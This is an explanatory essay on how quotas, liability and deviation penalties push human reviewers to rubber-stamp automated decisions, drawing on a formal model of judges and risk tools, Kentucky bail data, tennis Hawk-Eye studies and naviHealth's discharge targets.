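# Pressure to accept automated decisions and the loss of meaningful human control

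## Approving a decision without controlling it

Public agencies, hospitals, banks and armed forces use computer systems to propose decisions, and many require a person to approve each proposal before it takes effect. Lawmakers and managers treat that approval as a safeguard. It protects people only if the approver can refuse, and in many workplaces refusing is hard for reasons that have little to do with the case itself.

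In a hypothetical benefits office, a clerk opens a claim and sees a risk score at the top of her screen, with a proposal below it to suspend payment. She can click "accept" and move straight to the next claim, but to reject the proposal she must first fill in a form explaining why. The office expects her to finish 40 claims by the end of the day.

The score and the proposal are the automated output. The clerk is the reviewer, the person who must approve that output before it takes effect; in other settings the reviewer is a judge, a clinician or an officer. When she departs from the output, her decision is an override. The benefits office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and sets her working conditions. It chose the quota and the form, though it may not have written the software.

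In 2014 Poland's public employment services introduced a computer tool that sorted unemployed people by "employment potential". According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, the calculation determined what help a person could apply for. It placed 2% of the unemployed in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, and the rules made it difficult to move anyone to another profile. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska of the University of Warsaw conclude that profiling excluded many people from labour-market programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal.

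Lawyers and engineers would call the clerk a "human in the loop". In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the term as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". A human *on* the loop oversees the whole process, and when the human is *off* the loop, the process runs without human involvement or oversight. The three law professors consider this definition misleading but use it because most regulators think in those terms. They cite a count of more than forty government policies in the United States that require some kind of human oversight or involvement. They argue that policymakers often see a weakness in an algorithm and add a person to make up for it, without asking how the two will work together.

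The phrase "human in the loop" means that a person has a place in the process, but it doesn't specify what she can do there. A clerk is in the loop whether she studies each of forty files or just clicks through them. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a paper on the legal and technical design of such arrangements, makes a similar complaint. It covers set-ups that range from trivial monitoring to close interaction, and traces many of their failures to causes outside the human's control.

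### Why a reviewer agrees

Suppose she accepts the proposal to suspend payment. She may have opened the file, compared the claimant's income records with the declared income, and found that the system was right. This is justified agreement, and a deployer with a good system should expect it often.

She may also have accepted because she trusts the score too much. Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence, with or without outside pressure. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alarm. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, describes a 2023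 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with a classification suggested by an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. A research reading involves no waiting list and no manager counting disagreements, so over-trust is a likelier explanation than outside pressure. In The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times columnist recalls an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

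The reviewer may instead have accepted the output because of the quota and the form. Induced acceptance means accepting an automated output because of outside pressure (targets, rules, workload, cost, liability) when the reviewer would have decided the case differently on her own judgement or never formed a judgement of it.

The quota can put pressure on the clerk to accept the system's proposals even though nobody has ordered her to agree with them. Suppose she works an eight-hour day and needs ten minutes to read each file and twenty to complete each rejection form. Reading her forty files takes 400 minutes, which leaves 80 minutes, enough for four forms. If the system gets six claims wrong that day, she can correct four and still meet the quota. For the other two, she must miss the target, accept a proposal she believes is mistaken, or read faster. Reading each file in nine minutes would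 leave time for all six forms, but only if she still notices all six errors at that speed.

Where such conditions leave the reviewer no real chance of changing the outcome, the result is nominal review, or rubber-stamping, in which the review exists only on paper. Nominal review describes the arrangement, whereas induced acceptance describes a decision made within it. Other writers use other names for much the same thing. EDPS contrasts meaningful oversight with a "merely procedural formality" and borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions that follow a system's recommendations. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. It is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common the problem is.

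### The counterfactual test

Induced acceptance differs from the other two explanations in that the same person, with the same information, would have decided otherwise without the pressure. If the clerk had the same file and score but no quota, no form and no penalty for disagreeing, and would then reject the proposal, the pressure produced her acceptance. If she would still accept it, either she checked and agreed or she trusts the score too much.

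To tell those two apart, one has to change the output and keep the surroundings the same, for example by showing her the same file with a low score. If her decision always follows the score, whatever the file contains, she is deferring to the machine. Some influence is reasonable, since a reliable score is evidence about the claim.

In this test, "the same information" has to mean the whole file available to the clerk, not just the pages she had time to open. Otherwise a workload so heavy that she reads nothing would count as harmless, because a clerk who has read nothing has no grounds for deciding differently. The test also has to cover whether she would have formed her own view without the pressure, as well as whether she would have reached a different verdict. If the system is right in 34 of 40 cases, she would still have accepted most of the proposals she left unread had she read them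 properly. The claimants in those cases lose nothing in the result, but no person decided their claims. If she would have formed her own view without the pressure, her acceptance was induced even when the proposal was correct.

Nobody can rerun a past decision without the quota, and the office's records contain only the reviewer's click. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that a reviewer who approves most outputs unchanged may be working with a strong model or may be approving them as a formality, and that the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

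A British police example shows how hard it can be to tell why people follow an automated tool. In 2017 the Durham Constabulary began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias. This may be right, but officers would also have agreed with the tool frequently if it was usually right, or if they expected trouble after releasing someone it had marked as high risk.

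### Why the causes mix

In practice, the causes reinforce each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which the volume of activity exceeds human capacity to review it. The mechanisms it lists are partly psychological. Reviewers over-trust the outputs and stop maintaining their own understanding of the task, repeated approval requests wear down their scrutiny until review becomes a reflex, and in time they may lose the skills they would need to object. Over-trust is the reviewer's own response, but the volume of cases comes from outside, and she might never have developed that trust with five cases a day.

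Fear and deference can also influence the same decision. EDPS notes that operators may decline to override a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if its recommendation later proves correct, and that they may feel unqualified to challenge a system that works on complex data. A clerk who is unsure of herself has more to fear from the rejection form than a confident colleague under the same rule.

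Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for what happens when repeated satisfactory use raises people's reliance on a system faster than its performance warrants, and severe failures may be too rare to correct that reliance. A quota can probably start this process. For the first months the clerk accepts proposals unread because she has no time. Nothing visibly goes wrong, and she comes to believe that the score is sound. If the office then abolished the quota, she might keep accepting proposals unread. The counterfactual test, applied on that day, would point to automation bias, although pressure created the habit. Anyone applying the test therefore has to consider how long the pressure lasted as well as whether it was present when she clicked.

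### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the standard that people must control an automated system in substance, so that the system responds to human reasons and someone can rightly bear responsibility for what it does. Philosophers have worked out conditions for such control, but this working definition is enough to show why the clerk's click may fall short. Her name is on the decision, but her reasons may have had no influence on it.

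The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The term "human control" was already in use, for instance in a 2012 US Department of Defense directive. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the longer phrase to Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation concerned with harm from weapons. The British government had assured parliament that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) replied that this was too little, because even a fully autonomous weapon would have a human setting some parameters of its mission. A promise of human control, without further detail, therefore excludes almost nothing. Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack, with at least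 three requirements: adequate information for the operator and the planners about the target, the context and the likely effects; a positive action by a person to start the attack; and accountability for the outcome.

Later papers clarified what "meaningful" should exclude. Article 36 (2015) told the British government that meaningful control had to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to. Article 36 (2016) set out two premises. Most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and a human who presses "fire" on a computer's indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in a substantive sense. The word "meaningful" sets a minimum level of control but leaves that level open to negotiation. UNIDIR saw an advantage over talk of humans being in or on the loop, because the phrase "meaningful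 human control" draws attention to the quality of the control, but warned that people understand "meaningful" differently. For some it might mean enough time to intervene, exercise judgement or call off an attack.

In November 2026 the review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The conference gave no mandate to negotiate a legally binding treaty, although a binding protocol remains possible.

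The early formulations leave a gap in the case of the benefits office. The clerk may have all the information she needs, her click is a positive action, and the office can hold her to account, so on a literal reading she meets all three requirements of 2013. Yet she may be clear-headed, know that the proposal is wrong, and accept it because she has used up her four rejections for the day. Article 36 comes closer to her problem in a footnote to the same paper, where it remarks that choosing to comply with the law has value only in so far as people are free to choose otherwise. The remark concerns combatants and the laws of war, but it also applies to approval. We can learn little about a decision from the approval of someone who could not practically have refused it.

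### Where the pressure comes from, and what training can do about it

Reviewers face several kinds of pressure to accept automated decisions. They may be penalised more for a mistake made against the machine's advice than for the same mistake made in agreement with it. Targets and procedures, such as the clerk's quota and form or the Polish rules on changing a profile, can also discourage disagreement. Workload and cost are less visible pressures. An organisation saves money by giving each reviewer more cases, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that case-by-case human control, the strongest and slowest kind, turns into rubber-stamping as throughput rises. In war, the pace of operations adds similar pressure. The Straits Times describes military systems that leave the final decision to a person but shorten the time between finding a target and striking it from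 hours to minutes or even seconds.

Automation bias and pressure to accept automated decisions call for different remedies. To counter automation bias, a deployer can train reviewers with cases in which the system is known to be wrong, or redesign the screen so that reviewers record their own view before they see the score. Much of the research takes this approach. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) observes that the literature on automation bias usually centres on the operator, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that researchers have overlooked the work design of oversight, which it calls critical.

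Training may help the clerk recognise all six errors instead of four, but it does not remove her quota, and she will still have 80 minutes for the forms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists competence and authority as separate principles, and defines authority to mean that reviewers measured on throughput can override the system without harming their careers. EDPS (2026) includes organisational practices alongside training and technical safeguards in its checklist on human intervention. In the extreme case, a reviewer has plenty of expertise but no power. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, standardised school grades by algorithm in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS reports that Ofqual's external advisory group could not alter how the regulator applied the algorithm.

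Abolishing the quota will also change little if the clerk believes that the score is always right. The deployer therefore has to know which problem it has, and it has some incentive to diagnose bias, since a training course is usually cheaper than more staff. That diagnosis also places the fault with the reviewer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, quoted in The Straits Times, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the moral and legal blame when a complex automated system fails. If the benefits office disciplines the clerk for a wrong suspension but keeps the quota, her successor will face the same 80 minutes.

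## How a penalty for disagreeing changes decisions

When the clerk in the benefits office disagrees with the system, the clerk immediately loses the minutes it takes to fill in the form. Other reviewers face a penalty later, and only if the case turns out badly. If a judge releases a defendant against a risk tool's recommendation and he commits another crime, she will have to explain her decision, which will be harder than if the tool had recommended release. Her deviation cost is the extra loss she personally expects from an error made against the tool's recommendation, beyond the harm the error does. The loss could be an audit, a lawsuit, a lost election or embarrassment. Expecting this loss can change her decision even if it never happens.

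*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show how a penalty for disagreeing affects a reviewer who is otherwise close to ideal. The penalty leads her to agree with the machine too often, even though she understands what the recommendation means, gives it the right weight as evidence, and wants the same results as her institution.

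### The model

A judge must either jail a defendant before trial or release him. Jailing is the "safe" action and releasing is the "risky" one. The outcome is "bad" if the defendant, once free, would miss his court date or commit a new crime, and "good" if he would do neither. ("Safe" describes the judge's position and perhaps the public's. The defendant would choose another word.)

The judge can make two mistakes. Jailing someone who would have caused no trouble carries a loss of c_I, and releasing someone who then offends or disappears carries a loss of c_II. Correct decisions carry no loss. The judge and the institution agree on these values.

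The tool and the judge each have evidence that the other lacks. The tool bases its recommendation, "safe" or "risky", on patterns in a large database of past defendants, while the judge hears the defendant answer questions in court. She combines the recommendation with her own evidence to estimate the probability p that the outcome will be bad.

Releasing the defendant then has an expected cost of p × c_II, and jailing him has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_I. Release is the better choice as long as p × c_II is no greater than (1 − p) × c_I. Rearranged, this gives the highest risk at which she should still release:

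p* = c_I / (c_I + c_II)

Now add the deviation cost. If the tool recommends "safe", the judge releases anyway and the outcome is bad, she bears c_II plus an extra amount Δ_II. The institution bears only c_II. Her expected cost of release is now p × (c_II + Δ_II), and the highest risk at which she will release falls to

c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

A judge also faces an extra penalty, Δ_I, if she jails a harmless defendant against a recommendation to release him. This penalty raises the threshold to (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I), so she releases more people than she should.

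Δ_II is probably the larger of the two in many settings. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a judge who jails a harmless person may face no scrutiny, because nobody observes what that person would have done if released. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but will seldom face a malpractice suit, and a manager who rejects a good applicant never sees that applicant's work.

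### A defendant with a 20% risk

Suppose a judge assigns a loss of 1 to wrongly jailing someone and 3 to wrongly releasing someone, and expects an additional personal loss of 4 if a release against the tool's advice goes wrong. Without the additional loss, her threshold for jailing is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. With it, her threshold when the tool makes the "safe" recommendation to jail is 1/(1 + 3 + 4), or 0.125.

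Suppose the tool recommends jail for a defendant, and a judge, after considering everything, puts his risk at 20%. By the institution's own weights, releasing him has an expected loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and jailing him has one of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so she should release him. But her personal expected loss from releasing him is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, so she jails him.

This is induced acceptance without automation bias. The 20% estimate is correct and already accounts for the tool's recommendation, so better training in how to read the tool would not change her decision.

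Estimating how often this happens requires assumptions about how the evidence varies from case to case. In the paper's simplest example, the judge's evidence and the tool's evidence are independent numbers, H and M, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The outcome is bad whenever H and M add up to 1 or more. The tool recommends "safe" if M is above one half.

Once the judge hears "safe", she knows that M lies between 0.5 and 1. If her own number H is below 0.5, the chance of a bad outcome is 2H. An unpressured judge releases when 2H is at most 0.25, or H is at most 0.125, so she overrides 12.5% of the "safe" recommendations. With the penalty for disagreeing, she releases only when 2H is at most 0.125, so she overrides 6.25% of them.

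The formulas also give the average cost to the institution per case:

| Arrangement | "Safe" recommendations overridden | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a tool | none given | 0.375 |
| Tool, no deviation cost | 12.5% | 0.188 |
| Tool, deviation cost of 4 | 6.25% | 0.195 |
| Tool, judge never overrides "safe" | 0% | 0.219 |

Halving the overrides raises the average loss by only about 4%, because there were few overrides to begin with and those that disappear were fairly close calls. In this example, even a judge who never contradicts a "safe" recommendation does much better than a judge with no tool. But the defendants who are jailed because of the penalty for disagreeing have risks between 12.5% and 25%, and on average about 81% of them would have caused no trouble.

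### When advice is worse than none

The example illustrates two general results. Under Proposition 1, if the tool's rule for giving recommendations stays fixed and the penalty for deviating rises, the reviewer follows the recommendations at least as often as before. If the penalty grows without limit, she departs from them only when she is certain, and never in error.

By Proposition 2, the institution's expected loss never falls as the penalty for disagreeing with the tool rises, because the penalty leads the reviewer to ignore her own information. In some settings, the decisions are worse than if the tool had made no recommendation.

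This can happen with a useless tool. Suppose half of all defendants have a 20% risk and half an 80% risk, and the judge can tell which is which. Alone, she releases everyone at 20% and jails everyone at 80%. With the error costs used above, the average cost is 0.40. Then the court installs a tool that recommends jail or release at random. A judge with no deviation cost would learn to ignore it. With a deviation cost of 4, she jails the 20% defendants whenever the tool recommends jail, and the average cost rises to 0.45.

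Real tools are better than a coin toss, and the table shows that the benefits of a moderately informative tool can easily outweigh the distortions it causes. The danger is greatest when the reviewer knows much more than the machine but is still unsure about each case. If she were certain, she could override it without fear of being wrong.

These results depend on McLaughlin and Spiess's assumption that the judge and the institution agree on c_I and c_II. If a judge gave too much weight to the danger of releasing people, pressure to follow a lenient recommendation could improve her decisions by the institution's standards, even though some of her information would go unused. The results also depend on the judge interpreting the recommendation correctly, which many people fail to do.

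The model's main version also penalizes the reviewer only when she makes an error. The clerk, however, has to fill in her form whether her rejection is right or wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess treat such flat costs as an extension. A flat cost d for departing from "safe" lowers the threshold to (c_I − d) / (c_I + c_II). With error costs of 1 and 3, a flat cost of only 0.5 has the same effect as an error penalty of 4, because the reviewer incurs it every time she departs from the recommendation. A flat cost above 1 makes her accept a recommendation that she knows is wrong. The American care-management company naviHealth created a deviation cost by setting targets for keeping to its algorithm's predictions.

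A deviation cost can also come from the reviewer herself. In prospect theory, a standard account of how people choose under risk, people measure results against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if the recommended action becomes the reference point, the judge behaves as though she faced deviation costs, even if nobody would audit her. In the example, Δ_II would equal 4 for someone who feels losses about 2.3 times as strongly as gains. Her decisions could look exactly like those of a colleague who fears a lawsuit, but relaxing audit rules would help only the colleague.

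### Giving fewer recommendations

McLaughlin and Spiess take the penalty for deviating from a recommendation as given and ask how the tool's designer can work around it. One method is to make the distorting recommendation less often. In the uniform example, the best cut-off for recommending "safe" rises from 0.50 to about 0.52, which lowers the average loss only slightly, from 0.1953 to 0.1950.

Another method is to let the tool answer "don't know" in the middle range, which leaves the judge nothing to contradict. If she faces no penalty for disagreeing in those cases, the best three-way rule reduces the average loss to about 0.128. Most of this improvement comes from the extra information that a third answer conveys. Adding that answer reduces the average loss by about 0.067 when there is a penalty and by about 0.063 when there is none, so only about 0.004 of the reduction comes from relieving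 the pressure to agree.

Withholding a numerical risk score is harder to justify, because it removes information. But a judge who sees a high score may treat it as an instruction to jail the defendant, even if the tool makes no explicit recommendation. The designer can hide scores near the middle, which are the least informative about the right decision. This could only worsen the decisions of a judge who faces no penalty for disagreeing with the tool, but McLaughlin and Spiess construct an example in which hiding a narrow band of scores improves a pressured judge's decisions on balance.

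They also prove that, if the judge faces no penalty after a neutral answer from the tool, the designer can always find a rule under which judge and tool together do at least as well as the better of the two alone. That condition is hard to meet, because a judge who releases someone after the tool has answered "don't know" may still have to explain herself if he offends. Allowing the tool to answer "don't know" also doesn't help when it is confident and mistaken, which is when the judge's own evidence is most valuable.

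An online experiment gives some support to the idea of selective advice. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) asked participants to make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions and randomly varied the algorithm that advised them. Participants did best with an algorithm built on the assumption that people follow advice only where they are unsure, outperforming both unaided participants and the best algorithm working alone. However, the experiment did not test the effect of a penalty, since participants did not risk their careers by disagreeing.

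A more direct remedy is for the deployer to reduce the penalty. If the judge's penalty for deviating fell from 4 to 1, her threshold under a "safe" recommendation would rise from 0.125 to 0.20, just enough for her to release the defendant in the example. This takes no new software, but a court or hospital can reduce only the penalties it controls, such as those from its own audits, and not those from newspaper coverage.

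### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

In the model, recommendations change both what reviewers know and what they stand to lose. This is hard to test because a recommendation usually comes with new information, so a judge who follows it may be responding to that information. In Kentucky, however, judges had the information before they received recommendations.

The state has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. From March 2011, pretrial officers used a checklist that gave points for facts such as a missed court date or a pending case. Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. An officer phoned the judge to describe the case and could mention the risk level. The judge then set bail within a few minutes.

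A law that took effect in June 2011 added a recommendation that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the score. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk."

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses about 131,000 bail decisions to measure how judges responded to a law that recommended bail without money for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. If recommendations mattered only as information, the law would not have changed the decisions of judges who already knew the risk level. Before the law, judges set bail without money for about 31% of these defendants. That share then rose by 15 percentage points, or roughly half, relative to the share for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation.

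Albright then looks at defendants close to the cut-off of 14, whose scores differ by only one point. After the law, those just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive lenient bail than those just above. But the gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because a "high" label alarmed judges and because more of the defendants above the cut-off had felony convictions. Subtracting this earlier gap leaves an effect of about 6.2 percentage points from the recommendation. Judges gave lenient bail to 16% of defendants with a score of 14, so this is an increase of about 40%.

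The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so part of the change may have come from judges who were hearing it for the first time. Albright checks for this at the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation stays the same. The estimates there imply that judges had used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law. Allowing for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation had an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40%.

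The most convincing evidence comes from defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors. Judges could see without an algorithm that these defendants were low-risk, yet the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%. It is hard to attribute that increase to information the judges gained from the algorithm.

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to the legislature if a released defendant offended. Some judges in New York, where the law on bail had also changed, said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. But the Kentucky data record judges' decisions, not their fears. Judges may also have taken the law as a statement of what the legislature thought right, or found it slightly easier to agree than to give a reason. In the abstract on the Minneapolis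 Fed's website, Albright describes the mechanism more cautiously, referring only to "changing the cost of certain decisions".

The cover that a recommendation gives a judge also differs slightly from a penalty for disagreeing. McLaughlin and Spiess add a loss when a decision-maker errs by going against the recommendation, whereas Albright's model reduces the loss when a judge errs by following it. If the recommendation is to release, the added loss would apply to jailing a harmless person, an error that nobody sees, so it would probably be small. The reduction applies to a release that goes wrong, which everyone sees. The Kentucky results therefore support the general idea that recommendations alter incentives, but they offer little direct evidence of a penalty for disagreeing.

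Albright relies on anecdotes as evidence of a penalty for disagreeing. After a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime, a district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail didn't match the man's risk assessment. A school therapist described how hard it would be to let someone go after a system had labelled that person high-risk.

Elections provide better evidence. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines bail judges who run in competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. This is close to the comparison needed for the counterfactual test, because the tool stays the same while public scrutiny rises and falls. The result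 is consistent with a larger Δ_II before an election. But judges might have become harsher towards dangerous-looking defendants before an election even without the tool, so the recommendations may not explain the whole change.

Judges can still reject recommendations despite a penalty for disagreeing. If lenient bail in Kentucky rose by 15 points from 31%, judges demanded money from more than half of the defendants for whom the state recommended none. The American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, which used risk tools to reduce the jailing of low-risk offenders, had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied widely in how closely they followed the tools. Both findings can be right because bail terms and incarceration are different measures. A penalty moves the threshold for disagreeing, so a judge who starts far from that threshold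 may not change her decision.

### Tennis umpires under electronic review

Another weakness of bail studies is that researchers can't count the wrong decisions to jail, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers can count mistakes in tennis because the Hawk-Eye camera system records where the ball lands, with an average error of 3.6 mm according to its maker.

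From 2006, professional tournaments let players challenge a call and have Hawk-Eye check it. The stadium screen shows the result, so the crowd sees when a call was wrong. The study tests whether professionals shift their decisions when one kind of error becomes more unpleasant than another. This is a more basic part of the model than deference to a recommendation, which the study can't show because umpires and line judges make their calls without seeing the system's assessment.

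The consequences of reversing a wrong call depend on the type of error. If officials call a ball in and it was out, the reversal normally settles the point. If they call a ball out and it was in, the call has already stopped the rally, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players can dispute that decision too.

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares 109 men's tennis matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye recorded ball positions in both periods. Once players could challenge, officials called more of the closest balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls up to 20 mm inside it, the share wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. A tennis official who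 helped introduce the system told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to make more "in" calls.

Within a match, officials also became more likely to call close balls in after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call. The shift was 11.5 points larger than after a challenge that confirmed an "out" call. Overturned "in" calls made officials more likely to call later close balls out, but the effect was smaller. This fits the idea that officials most want to avoid the kind of reversal that starts an argument.

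The comparison wasn't randomised, and almost all the matches without challenges came earlier. When the researchers restricted it to tournaments observed both with and without challenges, the shift shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant. Officials may also have learned from the corrections or disliked the embarrassment, and the data can't separate these explanations.

It is unclear whether the calls became more accurate overall. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, reported that umpires lowered their overall mistake rate. The later version estimates a reduction of 1.1 percentage points for balls within 100 mm of the line, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. On serves within 20 mm of the line, mistakes rose by 7.3 percentage points. The safest reading is that the umpires exchanged one kind of error for another.

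A prospective buyer who estimates the value of such a system from past human decisions assumes that people will keep making the same mistakes once it is in place. In the tennis data, the resulting estimate is too low if mistaken "in" and "out" calls are equally serious and correcting them is free, but too high if a mistaken "in" call is more than about four times as serious as a mistaken "out" call.

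### When liability favours acceptance

Doctors face a more formal penalty, malpractice liability. To defend a claim, a doctor generally has to show that she followed the accepted norms of her profession. A machine's recommendation may depart from those norms, and lawyers have worried that doctors would reject unusual but beneficial advice to protect themselves.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment with 2,000 American adults as potential jurors. Each read one of four stories in which an AI system recommends standard or non-standard care, a physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more leniently if she accepted the advice. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not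 earn her similar leniency.

In the model's terms, a physician who rejects a recommendation for standard care faces a clear deviation cost because she goes against both the machine and her profession. When the machine recommends non-standard care, she must go against one or the other, and the two influences may roughly cancel out. The jurors' answers give her little legal reason to override such advice, contrary to what the lawyers had feared.

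In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), mock jurors considered a radiologist accused of overlooking an abnormality on a scan. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the system had also missed it. This difference is almost exactly Δ_II as McLaughlin and Spiess define it, since the radiologist's error and the resulting harm were the same in both cases and only the AI's advice differed.

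A radiologist who knows this has a reason to report whatever the system flags, even when she believes the flag is false. An unnecessary follow-up scan takes up the patient's time and causes worry, but it will rarely lead to a lawsuit against the radiologist. She has less incentive to agree with the system when it finds nothing and she suspects something. A jury might judge a missed cancer less harshly if the system missed it too, but a missed cancer is still the error most likely to get her sued, and ordering another test protects her. Liability can therefore push the same radiologist to accept positive results and override negative ones.

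Both experiments measured what lay people thought of a doctor in a short written story. Real juries hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and most disputes never reach a jury. Neither experiment studied whether doctors changed their decisions. A doctor's beliefs about juries determine the penalty she expects for disagreeing with the system, and she could overestimate or underestimate how harshly they would judge her.

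Concern for reputation can also lead reviewers to override the machine. Almog and colleagues cite experiments in which workers used AI advice less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. Agreeing with the machine damages a reviewer's reputation when superiors see reliance on it as a sign of incompetence. A court could create a similar penalty for agreeing by treating uncritical reliance as negligence, whatever the machine had recommended.

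A penalty for wrongly following advice could in principle offset the penalty for disagreeing. In the model, the two cancel out when they are in the same proportion as the losses from the errors themselves. The judge in the example expects an extra loss of 4, on top of the error's own loss of 3, if she wrongly releases someone against advice. Jailing a harmless person carries a loss of 1, so an extra loss of about 1.33 for doing so on the tool's advice would bring her threshold back to 0.25. But someone would have to find out that the defendant was harmless, and he has no opportunity to prove it from jail.

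## Targets, written justifications and managers' sign-off

Judges and doctors worry about what voters or juries may do after a bad outcome. An employer can put more regular pressure on reviewers, because it decides what counts as good work. It can describe a computer's prediction as advice and then grade reviewers on how closely their results match it. Nobody has to order them to agree, because they can see that agreeing earns a better grade.

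The best-documented example is naviHealth, an American company that manages patients' care after they leave hospital for private health insurers. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet, investigated it in 2023, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces their articles. The reporters relied on internal documents and interviews with former employees, most of whom spoke anonymously. UnitedHealth Group, which bought naviHealth in 2020, rejects their main conclusion. Patients and their families are suing both companies, and no court has yet decided who is right.

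### What nH Predict estimates

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. About half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money. After a stroke or a broken hip, a member may move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or therapy. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days there after a three-day hospital stay. A Medicare Advantage insurer pays for each day, so it has a financial interest in early discharge.

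NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates when that discharge will happen. A staff member enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities, including details such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software looks for similar people in a database of 6 million past patients. It then produces a report on the patient's likely progress and needs, with an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. For one man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, it estimated a stay of 17 days.

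This is a forecast of how long the patient will stay, based on how long similar patients stayed. The insurer has to decide whether the patient still needs daily skilled care that only such a facility can practically provide, which is a different question and can have a different answer. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who researches algorithmic bias at Berkeley, told Ross and Herman that length of stay also depends on family support, the patient's home and ability to pay. In the database, a patient who left on day 17 because her money ran out may look like one who had recovered by then. An average will also be too short for many patients who are sicker than their comparison group.

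NaviHealth has published no study of how accurate the predictions are. Several former employees found the tool helpful for understanding what a patient was likely to need, but objected to how managers used it.

### A target of 3%, then 1%

NaviHealth's care coordinators are mostly nurses and therapists who follow patients through their stay. According to internal documents that STAT's Ross and Herman obtained, the company's 2022 goal for coordinators was to keep stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected. For 2023, it narrowed the goal to less than 1%.

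The company calculated the difference across patients. If the tool projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could add up to no more than 101 days. A coordinator could therefore give one patient extra time if others left early, which is the best argument that the target left room for judgement.

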